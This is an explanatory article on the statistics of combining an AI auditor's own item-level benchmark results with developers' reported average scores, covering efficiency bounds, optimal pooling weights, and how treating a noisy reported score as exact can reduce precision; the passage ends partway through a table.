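# Can an auditor combine its own AI test results with developers' reported benchmark scores?

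## What does an auditor have, and what does a developer report?

An AI auditor is someone outside the company that built a model who tests it and reports what it can do. Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that auditors increasingly serve as independent checks on the companies with the most powerful models, although no standard yet defines a rigorous audit.

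An auditor typically has task-by-task results from its own tests of a model, along with the developer's published scores, which are nearly always averages. Medical researchers are sometimes in a similar position, when they have full records for one group of patients but only published averages for another. Statisticians have worked out how much such averages can improve an estimate, and how they can make it worse. The same theory applies to AI evaluation, if the auditor is careful about what the developer's average measures.

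### Benchmarks, items and protocols

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a way of grading the answers. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each graded pass or fail by running a suite of software tests on the model's code. The score is the average grade across items, which for pass/fail grading is the share of items the model passes.

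A test's protocol is everything that fixes how the test runs: the model version, prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and grading. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, uses the word in much the same way. Protocols can vary widely even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts, with default temperatures (a setting for how random the model's answers are) ranging from 0 to 1. The prompt typically matters little for recent models on a test that simple. But on SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent, changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi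 K2 Thinking. A model can therefore have different scores on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the protocol.

### Why use someone else's scores?

An auditor's own test results are limited mostly because testing costs money. Benchmarks used to be cheap, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, still describes them as particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but they have become more expensive. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, put the cost of running Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort on its own set of tests at $3.76 per task. At that price, 400 tasks cost about $1,500. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes 1,600 tasks and about $6,000 for one model under one protocol.

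Longer tasks cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. It puts a single pass over nine models and nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000, and eight passes at roughly $320,000. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported on an investigation by the independent evaluator METR that used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. OpenAI covered that cost. Few auditors can afford this, and one that accepts the money from a developer has to explain how it remains independent.

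The developer has already run its tests and published the average scores, which are free to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises auditors to compare their early results with developers' scores, since a large gap may mean that the auditor is testing a badly configured copy of the model. Pooling goes beyond this check by including the reported score in the auditor's estimate.

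### Item-level results and averages

An auditor has item-level results from its own tests, meaning a table with one row per item. The developer has item-level results too, but it usually publishes only one number. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, almost none of the item-level output of expensive evaluations is available for other teams to build on.

An average loses the way in which results vary together. Suppose an auditor runs the same 400 tasks under two protocols, and the model passes 200 of them each time. Here are two hypothetical ways in which that could happen:

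| Result | Protocols mostly agree | Protocols unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under both | 180 | 100 |
| Passes under the first only | 20 | 100 |
| Passes under the second only | 20 | 100 |
| Fails under both | 180 | 100 |
| Pass rate under each protocol | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation | 0.8 | 0 |

The averages are identical. But if the protocols mostly agree, a task's result under one almost determines its result under the other, while if they are unrelated, it doesn't help predict it. The correlation measures this relationship on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The two averages alone aren't enough to calculate it. How useful a reported score is to an auditor depends heavily on this correlation, which the auditor can compute from its own items without the developer's help.

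### Estimates and their errors

Before calculating anything, the auditor has to choose a target quantity, written τ, such as the share of all tasks in some large pool that the model would pass. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. An auditor who asks whether a model can find software flaws rarely cares about 400 particular flaws, so generalized accuracy is usually the right target. It is also more uncertain, because the auditor may have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives formulas for this uncertainty by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool, which may be hypothetical.

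An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of the target. For example, dividing passes by tasks gives an estimate of 50.5% for 202 passes in 400 tasks. The estimate would vary from one draw of 400 tasks to another, and its standard deviation over repeated draws is the standard error. For pass/fail items, Miller computes the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed pass rate and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.505 × 0.495/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard error.

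Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many draws. If a lax grader accepts some wrong answers and raises estimates by 3 points on average, the bias is 3 points, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. Mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, it is 2.5² + 3² = 15.25, the square of about 3.9 points. A slightly biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its variance is enough smaller, so a reported score with a small bias can still be useful.

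A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 45.6% to 55.4%. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value, and it should be 95%. With the lax grader, the bias is 1.2 standard errors, which reduces coverage to about 78%, assuming a normal distribution. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error halves, so the interval narrows around a wrong value. The same bias is then 2.4 standard errors, and coverage drops to about 33%.

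### What the reported score may be measuring

The developer's reported score is also an estimate. It estimates the reported quantity, written β, which need not equal τ. *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) develops the theory for combining detailed data from one study with a summary from another when the two may estimate different quantities. The paper applies the theory to a treatment for a stomach infection, but the mathematics does not depend on the medical setting.

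Sometimes the developer reports the same quantity that the auditor wants. This happens when the auditor checks a developer's claim by running the developer's published protocol on fresh tasks. The best pooled estimate is then an average of the two scores, with each score weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, so a score with half the variance counts twice as much. Researchers who combine published medical trials have long used this method.

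More often, I would guess from how much protocols vary, the developer reports something related.

The auditor may want the pass rate with an ordinary customer's tools and budget, for example, while the developer reports the pass rate with its own scaffold and a generous budget. These scores estimate different things, so simply averaging them would be a mistake. The auditor can still use the reported score if it also runs the developer's protocol on its own tasks and compares the result with the reported score. If its result is 3 points lower, and the conditions are the same, the auditor has probably drawn a somewhat hard set of tasks. Those tasks will have lowered its result under customer conditions too, so it should adjust that result upward. The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly results under the two protocols are correlated and on how noisy the reported score is.

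A developer's score on an unrelated task does not make the auditor's estimate more precise. If the auditor tests a model on finding software flaws and the developer reports a translation score, the sampling error in one test is unrelated to the sampling error in the other, and Hu and colleagues prove that precision does not improve without such a link. The theory requires a correlation between one model's results on the same items. The tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others is a correlation across models, and using it would require a further statistical model with its own assumptions.

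### What pooling assumes

The theory makes two assumptions. One is that the reported score is an approximately normal estimate of β with a known variance. This means that if the developer repeated its test on new draws of tasks, its scores would scatter around β in roughly a bell curve, and the auditor knows how wide the curve is. For a pass/fail average over a reasonably large number of independent tasks, the bell curve is a safe approximation, and the auditor can calculate its width from the score and the number of tasks. The auditor cannot calculate the width this way if the developer leaves out the number of tasks, or if the score is the best of several runs.

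The other assumption, transportability, is that β has the same value in the developer's test as in the auditor's. β need not equal τ, so the developer may report a quite different quantity from the one the auditor wants. Transportability still holds if the auditor would get the developer's value by running the developer's protocol on a very large number of its own tasks. It fails if, say, the developer tested another version of the model or dropped the hardest tasks without disclosing it. The reporting bias, h, is the value of β in the developer's reporting minus its value under the auditor's conditions. If, over a very large number of tasks, the developer's test would give 53% and the auditor's version of it 50%, h is 3 percentage points.

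### A worked case

All the calculations that follow use one hypothetical case. An auditor draws 400 tasks at random from a large pool and scores each one twice, once under its own protocol and once under the developer's published protocol. The developer reports its average score on other tasks from the same pool.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of tasks the auditor runs | 400 |
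| m | Number of tasks behind the reported score | varies |
| ρ | The ratio m/n | varies |
| Y | Pass or fail under the auditor's protocol | standard deviation 0.5 |
| X | Pass or fail under the developer's protocol | standard deviation 0.5 |
| τ | Pass rate for Y over the whole pool | near one half |
| β | Pass rate for X over the whole pool | near one half |
| | Correlation between Y and X | 0.8 |

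From its own results alone, the auditor estimates τ with a standard error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The reported score has a standard error of 0.5/√m, which is also 2.5 points if the developer ran 400 tasks and 1.25 points if it ran 1,600.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and probably too high. A model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, which limits how closely two sets of results can agree. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of passing varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Differences between items then account for a variance of 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, so two single runs under the same protocol would correlate at only one third. A correlation of 0.8 would require most items to be ones that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

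The second set of runs also takes testing effort that the auditor could spend on its own protocol. With the same 800 runs, the auditor could have tested 800 tasks under that protocol and reduced its standard error to about 1.8 points without any help from the developer. But an auditor who wants to check the developer's claim will run the developer's protocol anyway, so for that auditor, combining the results helps if it brings the standard error below 2.5 points.

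Hu and colleagues warn that outside summaries can reduce precision or introduce bias when researchers use them carelessly. The auditor therefore needs to know whether adding the developer's score can raise its standard error above the original 2.5 points, and whether it can detect or limit any reporting bias in that score.

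## How much precision can a reported score add?

In the worked case, a reported score from 1,600 tasks can reduce the auditor's standard error from 2.5 points to 1.7, but no reported score can reduce it below 1.5, however many tasks the developer ran. These calculations use a formula that Hu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in May 2026, and they assume transportability, so the reporting bias h is zero.

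### Influence functions

A pass rate over 400 tasks is an average, so it is easy to see what each task contributes to the error. Suppose the true pass rate is 50%. A task that the model passes scores 1, which is 0.5 above the truth, and it pulls the estimate up by 0.5/400, or 0.125 points. A task that the model fails pulls the estimate down by the same amount. The total error is the sum of these 400 pulls:

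Ȳ − τ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − τ)

The function φ(Y) = Y − τ is the influence function of the sample mean. It averages zero over the whole pool of tasks, so its variance is E(φ²), which is 0.25 here. Dividing by n = 400 gives the variance of the estimate, 0.000625, so the standard error is 0.025.

Many estimators that are not plain averages behave like averages in large samples. For example, an auditor might estimate the cost per solved task, R, by dividing the total bill by the number of passes. The error of that ratio is very nearly the average of (C − RY)/τ over the tasks, where C is the cost of a task, and the remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n. Statisticians call such estimators asymptotically linear, and the function being averaged is again the influence function.

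Influence functions also give the covariance between the errors of two estimates. If η(X) = X − β is the influence function for the pass rate under the developer's protocol, the covariance between the auditor's two errors is E(φη)/n. In the worked case, E(φη) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is positive because a harder sample of tasks lowers both of the auditor's pass rates.

### The efficiency bound

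With the same 400 results, some rules can be more precise than the sample mean if the true value happens to be one the rule favors. A trivial example is a rule that always answers "50%", which has no sampling error and is exactly right if the truth is 50%. A subtler example, from the statistician Joseph Hodges, uses the sample mean but replaces it with a favored value whenever the two are close. That estimator is extremely precise if the favored value is true, but does badly if the truth is slightly above or below it.

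To exclude such tricks, the theory is limited to regular estimators. An estimator is regular if, in large samples, the distribution of its error stays the same when the true value shifts by about the size of the sampling error. The efficiency bound covers "well-behaved" estimators, meaning those that are both regular and asymptotically linear.

When a statistical model of the data has only a few unknown parameters, the Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest possible variance of an estimate. An auditor has no such model, and has no reason to believe that a short formula describes how one AI model's results vary across tasks. But each few-parameter model that contains the truth is an easier version of the auditor's problem, because someone who knew that model was right would know more than the auditor does. The auditor therefore can't beat the Cramér–Rao bound for the hardest of these easier problems.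 This largest Cramér–Rao bound is called the efficiency bound.

For a pass rate with no further assumptions, the efficiency bound is the variance of Y, and the sample mean reaches it. A version of this result also covers irregular estimators. *Efficient Semiparametric Inference for Distributed Data with Blockwise Missingness* (2025) states that no estimator has a smaller mean squared error "in the local minimax sense", which means judging each estimator by its worst performance near the truth. An auditor who wants a standard error below 2.5 points from 400 tasks needs more information.

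### If the auditor knew β exactly

Suppose the auditor knew that the pass rate under the developer's protocol is exactly 51% over the whole pool, and its own run of that protocol on its 400 tasks gave 48%, which is 3 points low. The results under the two protocols have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8, so the best linear prediction is that the result under the auditor's own protocol is also low, by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. The auditor should add 2.4 points to that result.

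This removes the predictable part of the error. The influence function becomes

φ − {E(φη)/E(η²)} η

which is what remains of φ after a regression on η. The remaining variance is a share 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the original, so the standard error falls to 2.5 × √0.36 = 1.5 points. Bickel and colleagues established the general result in 1993. It is the source of the 1.5-point floor, since a reported score can't tell the auditor more about β than the exact value would.

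### From one data set to a data set plus a summary

A real reported score has its own sampling error, which the classical theory doesn't cover. That theory assumes independent observations from a single distribution. The auditor's 400 tasks fit this assumption, but the reported score is a single number from the developer's distribution, with a variance that depends on m. *Efficient Estimation Under Data Fusion* (2021) extends the theory to several data sets. It gives efficiency bounds for combining individual records from sources that each match some part of the target population, and illustrates the gains with two HIV vaccine trials. Its method requires those records, but the developer has published only an average.

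Hu and colleagues treat the reported score as an additional observation and ask what a well-behaved estimator can do with it. If the auditor makes no assumptions about how results are distributed, the answer is simple. In large samples every such estimator amounts to

auditor's own estimate − ξ × discrepancy

where the discrepancy is the auditor's own estimate of β minus the reported score, and ξ is a weight. Estimators differ only in the weight.

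Regularity requires the auditor to use the discrepancy rather than the reported score alone. Suppose tasks became slightly easier under the developer's protocol but not under the auditor's. The reported score would rise, and so would an estimator that added a fraction of it, although τ had not changed. The discrepancy would not change, because the auditor's own estimate of β would rise by the same amount as the reported score.

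The variance of the pooled estimate, multiplied by n, is

E(φ²) − 2ξE(φη) + ξ²{E(η²) + Σ₁/ρ}

The middle term is the benefit of correcting for an unusual draw of tasks. The last term is the cost of bringing in the noise in the discrepancy, some of it from the auditor's run of the developer's protocol and some from the developer's own test. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives the best weight, E(φη)/{E(η²) + Σ₁/ρ}, and putting that weight back into the expression gives the smallest possible variance. In the general form, which allows for several targets and several reported scores, it is

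B = E(φφ′) − E(φη′) {Σ₁/ρ + E(ηη′)}⁻¹ E(φη′)′

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| B | Efficiency bound: smallest variance of the pooled estimate, multiplied by n | depends on ρ |
| E | Average over the auditor's whole pool of tasks | |
| φ | Influence function of the auditor's best estimate of τ from its own data | Y − τ |
| η | Influence function of the auditor's best estimate of β from its own data | X − β |
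| ′ | Transpose, which matters only with several quantities | |
| E(φφ′) | Variance of φ | 0.25 |
| E(ηη′) | Variance of η | 0.25 |
| E(φη′) | Covariance of φ and η | 0.20 |
| Σ₁ | Variance of the reported score, multiplied by m | 0.25 |
| ρ | m/n | varies |

The first term of B is the precision the auditor could reach alone. The rest is the gain from using the reported score, which can never be negative. This gain increases with the covariance between the auditor's two errors and decreases with the noise in the reported score.

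### Why no estimator does better

Minimizing over ξ gives the right answer, but the full proof relies on a stronger result called a convolution theorem. Hu and colleagues begin with a model that has a few unknown parameters. Its log-likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameter values fits the data, is a sum over the auditor's items plus one term for the reported score β̃. That term, −(m/2)(β̃ − β)²/Σ₁, is the logarithm of a bell curve and adds the developer's information to the auditor's.

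They then shift the parameters by a small amount, of order 1/√n, and work out how the distribution of the estimator's error must respond, once from regularity and once from the likelihood. The two results agree only if the error splits into two independent parts. One part is normal with variance B/n and is the same for every estimator. The other depends on the estimator and can only add variance. Finally, they extend this result to models without a finite list of parameters by approximating them with a sequence of simpler ones.

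In large samples, any well-behaved estimator is therefore equivalent to the best estimator plus unrelated noise. The auditor's own pass rate, for example, has a variance of 6.25 squared points. If the reported score comes from 1,600 tasks, this equals the best estimator's variance of 3.05 plus 3.20 of noise. Ignoring the reported score is like pooling the two scores efficiently and then adding a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

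The theorem assumes that the reported score has a smooth density. A pass/fail average doesn't have one, because it can take only m + 1 values. This hardly matters in practice, because the variance of the efficient estimator follows from the ordinary central limit theorem, which doesn't require a smooth density.

### The efficient pooled estimator

With the best weight, the estimator is

pooled estimate = auditor's own estimate − E(φη′) {Σ₁/ρ + E(ηη′)}⁻¹ × discrepancy

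The auditor can calculate the weight from its own item-level results and the reported score's standard error and number of tasks. In the worked case, the weight is 0.8ρ/(1 + ρ), and using the reported score multiplies the variance by 1 − 0.64ρ/(1 + ρ). For m = 1,600, ρ is 4, so the weight is 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64 and the variance factor is 1 − 0.64 × 4/5 = 0.488. The standard error falls from 2.5 points to 2.5 × √0.488, or about 1.7 points.

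| Developer's tasks (m) | Weight on the discrepancy | Variance factor | Standard error (points) | Tasks needed for the same precision without the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.872 | 2.3 | 459 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.680 | 2.1 | 588 |
| 1,600 | 0.64 | 0.488 | 1.7 | 820 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.360 | 1.5 | 1,111 |

Suppose the auditor measures 50.5% under its own protocol and 48% under the developer's, and the developer reports 51%. The discrepancy is 48 − 51 = −3 points. If the reported score is based on 1,600 tasks, the pooled estimate is 50.5 + 0.64 × 3 = 52.4%. If it is based on only 100, the reported score may itself be off by several points, and the auditor should raise its estimate only to 51.0%.

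These gains come from a correlation of 0.8 and depend on its square. At a correlation of one third, the figure in Miller's example for two single runs of the same protocol, the variance factor for m = 1,600 is 1 − (1/9) × (4/5) = 0.91, so the standard error falls only from 2.5 to 2.4 points. Repeated attempts at each task raise the correlation by averaging out luck. In the same example, averaging eight attempts per task under each protocol would raise it to 0.8 but require eight times as many runs.

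Both the bound and the estimator are large-sample results, so they need checking on samples of ordinary size. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a treatment study with 500 patients, in which an outside study reported only regression coefficients. Pooling reduced the typical (root mean squared) error from 0.125 to 0.109 with 200 outside patients, and from 0.129 to 0.064 with 2,000. The pooled estimator's 95% intervals covered the true value between 93.6% and 95.2% of the time in all their settings, including some with only 200 patients in the main study.

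The gain was smaller in the real example. The main trial had 362 patients, and the outside hospital reported the average result for 110 patients on the standard treatment. Pooling this average with the trial data reduced the standard error of the estimated treatment effect from 4.4 to 3.9 percentage points.

### When the developer reports the target itself

If β is τ, then φ and η are the same function, and the formula reduces to inverse-variance weighting. With equal variances per task, the weight on the discrepancy is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is m/(m + n). The pooled estimate is then

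(n × auditor's pass rate + m × reported score)/(n + m)

That is the pass rate over all the tasks that anyone ran. The variance factor is 1/(1 + ρ), so reports from 100, 400 and 1,600 tasks give standard errors of 2.2, 1.8 and 1.1 points. A developer with enough tasks could make the standard error as small as it liked, but the result would be almost entirely the developer's reported score. At m = 1,600, that score already has four fifths of the weight.

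### When an average is as good as the full results

Hu and colleagues show that an auditor often could not do much better with the developer's item-level results than with the reported score. If the developer shared all its data, the bound would change only in that Σ₁ would become the smallest variance any estimator of β could reach with that data. A plain average over all the tasks already reaches this variance, so publishing only the average loses no precision.

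A reported pass/fail score of 53% on 1,600 tasks means 848 passes and 752 failures. A list of the individual results, without any description of the tasks, would add no information about β.

An average does lose precision if the developer computes it wastefully. If the developer ran 1,600 tasks but published the average over a random half of them, the auditor could reach a precision of only 1.9 points instead of 1.7. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish efficient summaries and note that the loss matters less when the outside study is much larger than the auditor's.

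An auditor who suspects that the developer's tasks were easier than its own could also use item-level results to reweight those tasks, which it can't do with only an average. *Data-Adaptive Integration with External Summary Data for Outcome Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that an outside average is often easy to obtain but carries no detailed information about the distribution behind it.

Detailed records can help even when their measurements are too crude to answer the question alone. In *Borrowing Information from an Unidentifiable Model*, Wang, Ma and Zhao (2025) studied a main data set with people's body mass index and an outside one that recorded only whether each person was overweight. The outside data alone can't determine how body mass index depends on a person's characteristics, but they still add precision. One of the paper's two estimators is guaranteed to beat weighted least squares,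 a standard regression method, applied to the main data alone. A similar case would arise in AI evaluation if an auditor awarded partial credit and a developer released pass/fail results with a description of each task.

### When the gain is zero

The gain disappears when E(φη′) = 0, meaning the influence functions are uncorrelated, as in the earlier example of a translation score and a test of finding software flaws. The best weight is then zero, so the efficient estimator is just the auditor's own result.

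Even a score on the same tasks can be useless. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task in the pool, which tasks it passes is pure luck and the correlation is zero, as in the "protocols unrelated" column of the earlier table. Pooling helps only when some tasks are harder than others for the model and mostly the same tasks are hard under both protocols.

The gain in precision depends on the square of the correlation, so a negative correlation helps as much as a positive one of the same size. If the auditor is estimating how often a model complies with harmful requests, a reported refusal rate is as useful as a reported compliance rate.

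Regression is a less obvious case. Suppose an auditor gives the model web access on some tasks and not on others, then fits a logistic regression, the standard method for pass/fail results, to estimate the effect of web access after allowing for task length. The developer publishes a logistic regression that predicts passing from task length alone. It covers the same model and the same kind of task, so it ought to help the auditor's estimate.

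The developer's published regression doesn't make the auditor's estimate of the effect of web access more precise. Hu and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2, which confirms a conjecture that Zhang and colleagues made in 2020. The auditor estimates this effect from the variation in web access that task length doesn't explain, while the developer's regression uses only variation in task length. If the auditor's model is correct, the errors from these two sources are uncorrelated, so the covariance between the regression's estimate and the estimated effect of web access is exactly zero. The regression can still sharpen the auditor's estimate of the effect of task length.

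The result depends on the model's assumptions, particularly about the noise. Hu and colleagues simulated an ordinary linear regression in which the noise varied strongly between observations, with 500 observations in the main study and 2,000 in the outside study. The outside study again left out the variable of interest, but this time pooling reduced the typical error of that variable's coefficient, though by only about 6%.

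### Counting the cost

Unless the auditor and the developer use the same protocol, the auditor must run its tasks a second time, under the developer's protocol, to pool the results. If a run costs the same under either protocol, the auditor could instead test 400 more tasks under its own protocol, which would halve the variance. Pooling with a report from 1,600 tasks would multiply the variance by 0.49, which is essentially no better, even assuming a generous correlation of 0.8 between results under the two protocols. Pooling reduces the variance more than testing new tasks does only if the developer ran more than about 1,430 tasks. Pooling with reports the size of GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and SWE-bench Verified (500) would give standard errors of about 2.2 and 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for testing 400 more tasks.

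The comparison changes if a run costs more under one protocol than the other. Let c be the price of a run under the developer's protocol divided by the price under the auditor's. Instead of pooling, the auditor could spend the same money testing n(1 + c) tasks under its own protocol, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + c). Pooling is the better use of the money if its variance factor is smaller than 1/(1 + c). The table gives the break-even value of c for a report from 1,600 tasks.

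| Correlation | Standard error with pooling (points) | Floor (points) | Pooling pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.84 |

At a correlation of one third, pooling is worthwhile only if the developer's protocol costs less than a tenth as much per task as the auditor's. Developers often use large computing budgets for their headline scores, so their cost per task could easily be higher than the auditor's. If the two costs are equal, the correlation has to exceed √0.5, or about 0.71, for pooling to be worthwhile, even if the developer ran an unlimited number of tasks.

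Additional reported scores have diminishing returns. Hu and colleagues show that a second reported score never raises the efficiency bound, but lowers it only by adding information the first doesn't supply. Suppose two separate outside tests, each with 1,600 tasks, report pass rates under different protocols. Both correlate at 0.8 with the auditor's results and at 0.9 with each other. Using both gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.7 for one. To use both, the auditor would need to run each of its tasks three times, once under each outside protocol and once under its own. The same number of runs would cover 1,200 tasks under its own protocol alone and give a standard error of 1.4 points.

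The cost disappears if the developer reports the target itself, since the auditor's one set of runs then estimates both τ and β, or if the auditor is running the developer's protocol anyway to check the developer's claim. The improvement is then free, provided that the reported score is unbiased and comes from different tasks. (The formula changes when both sides run the same ones.)

### Estimating the gain in advance

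An auditor can estimate the value of outside information before acquiring it, instead of guessing the correlation. *Is External Information Useful for Data Fusion?* (Dai, Shao and Chen, 2025) shows how to do this with θ₀, which is the efficiency bound with the outside information divided by the bound without it. A value of 1 means that the information is useless, and 1 − θ₀ is the largest possible proportional reduction in variance.

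When the target is an average and the outside information is the average of a related variable, the measure is

θ₀ = (1 − ν) × (unexplained variance of Y)/(total variance of Y) + ν

where ν = n/(n + m) and the unexplained variance is what remains after a linear regression of Y on X. In the worked case with m = 1,600, ν is 0.2 and the unexplained share is 0.36, so θ₀ = 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.488, the same factor as before. Everything in the formula comes from the auditor's own data except m.

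To estimate θ₀, Dai and colleagues split the data into five parts and predict Y in each part with a regression fitted to the other four, so that no observation is used to predict its own Y. The usual formula for the confidence interval fails when the outside information is useless, because the main errors in the numerator and denominator cancel. They avoid this by estimating the numerator from one half of the data and the denominator from the other half. In simulations with 500 to 2,000 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.6% and 95.1% of the time when the outside information was useful, and more than 95% of the time when it was useless.

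They also tried the method on a US health survey of 6,550 people, estimating average systolic blood pressure with the help of outside data on the age and body mass index of additional people. They estimated that the outside averages of those two variables would give 26% of the variance reduction achieved by taking blood pressure readings from the same number of new people, and that individual records would give 29%. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and the authors concluded that the averages were the better choice because they are easier to obtain. In the worked case, the corresponding figure is the squared correlation, 64%.

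An AI auditor could apply this idea by running both protocols on its first 100 tasks as a pilot. When both pass rates are near one half, the correlation is 1 minus twice the share of tasks on which the results disagree. If the true correlation is one third, the pilot estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 and will almost certainly fall well short of the 0.71 that pooling needs when both protocols cost the same to run. The auditor can then stop running the developer's protocol and spend the rest of its budget on its own protocol. If the true correlation is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.06, and the estimate would usually be high enough to justify continuing if the developer's test was large.

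An auditor can't tell from a pilot whether the reported score is biased. For information that may be biased, Dai and colleagues interpret 1 − θ₀ as an upper limit on the improvement, which the auditor would reach only if the bias were zero.

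## How can adding a reported score make an estimate less precise?

An auditor who treats a reported score as exact can get a less precise estimate than one who ignores it. In the worked case, using a score from 100 tasks this way raises the standard error from 2.5 points to 4.3, while the efficient pooled estimator lowers it to 2.3 with the same score. Hu and colleagues called this loss the efficiency paradox in an early version of their paper. The loss does not come from bias, and the calculations still assume that h is zero.

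### Summaries as exact constraints

The practice began with outside figures that were almost exact. Qin (2000), in *Combining parametric and empirical likelihoods*, credits Imbens and Lancaster with pointing out in 1994 that census reports give "nearly exact knowledge" of some population averages. Qin showed how to use such knowledge through empirical likelihood, which weights each observation using the most likely set of weights that agrees exactly with the outside figure.

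An auditor could do the same with a reported score. Take the earlier example, in which the auditor measures 50.5% under its own protocol and 48% under the developer's, and the developer reports 51%. On 400 tasks, that is 202 passes and 192 passes. Suppose that 177 of the 192 tasks passed under the developer's protocol also pass under the auditor's, along with 25 of the other 208. To match the reported score, the auditor gives 51% of the total weight to the 192 tasks and 49% to the 208. Each of the 192 now counts as about 1.06 tasks, and each of the others as about 0.94. The reweighted pass rate under the auditor's own protocol is

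0.51 × 177/192 + 0.49 × 25/208 = 0.529

The auditor would get the same 52.9% by assuming that β is exactly 51% and correcting for an unlucky draw of tasks, since 50.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 52.9. This method, called the plug-in estimator, gives 52.9% no matter how many tasks the developer ran.

In *Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model Calibration Using Summary-Level Information* (2016), Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to regression. In their setting, a large outside study has published the coefficients of a simple model, and a researcher with a smaller but more detailed data set wants to fit a richer one. The researcher considers only versions of the richer model that imply exactly the published coefficients for the simple model. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this constraint makes the estimates more precise in large samples when those coefficients are fixed at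 their true values.

Their simulations supported this. With 1,000 people in the main study, the standard error of one coefficient fell from 0.097 to 0.020. But the outside coefficients came from the same very large data set in every run, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when those coefficients are noisy.

Noise in the outside coefficients would hardly have mattered in Chatterjee and colleagues' real example, a model of breast cancer risk, because the outside consortium had nearly ten times as many people as the main study (27,098 versus 2,827). They also enlarged their standard errors to allow for uncertainty in the outside coefficients, but this doesn't change the estimate, which still relies on those coefficients as heavily as if they were exact. They suggested that future methods might impose the constraints in a "softer" fashion.

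According to *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024), the noise can be ignored only if the outside sample is much larger than the main one. A census meets this condition easily. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500, would not meet it for an auditor with 400 tasks of its own.

### The variance of the plug-in estimator

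Hu and colleagues illustrate the paradox with a simple case from semi-supervised learning, where researchers have both X and Y for some observations and only X for others. The worked case has the same structure. Write Ȳ and X̄ for the auditor's pass rates under its own protocol and the developer's, β̃ for the reported score, and ζ for the slope from a regression of Y on X, which is cov(X,Y)/var(X), or 0.8 here. Then

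plug-in estimate = Ȳ − ζ(X̄ − β̃)

Subtracting τ and splitting the discrepancy at the true β gives the error:

error = {(Ȳ − τ) − ζ(X̄ − β)} + ζ(β̃ − β)

The part in braces depends only on the auditor's tasks. It is the error that would remain if the auditor knew β, and its variance, multiplied by n, is var(Y) − cov(X,Y)²/var(X). The last part depends only on the developer's tasks. Its variance is ζ²var(X)/m, which after multiplying by n becomes cov(X,Y)²/var(X) × 1/ρ. The two sets of tasks are separate, so the variances add:

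n × variance = var(Y) − (1 − 1/ρ) cov(X,Y)²/var(X)

For the auditor's own result, the right-hand side is var(Y). If ρ is below 1, then 1/ρ is above 1, so the quantity in brackets is negative and the plug-in estimator has the larger variance. If the two tests are the same size, the variances are equal.

Knowing the true β would remove most of the error from an unusually hard or easy draw of the auditor's tasks, but the developer's tasks may have been unusually hard or easy too. Using the reported score in place of β therefore replaces that error with error from the developer's draw, which makes the estimate more precise only if the developer's test was larger. A reported score from 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, twice that of the auditor's own estimate of β.

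For m = 100, the formula gives 0.25 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.73. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 points. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes, including those of the two benchmarks.

| Developer's tasks (m) | Plug-in standard error (points) | Efficient standard error (points) | Plug-in weight | Efficient weight | Own tasks that would match the plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
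| 100 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 137 |
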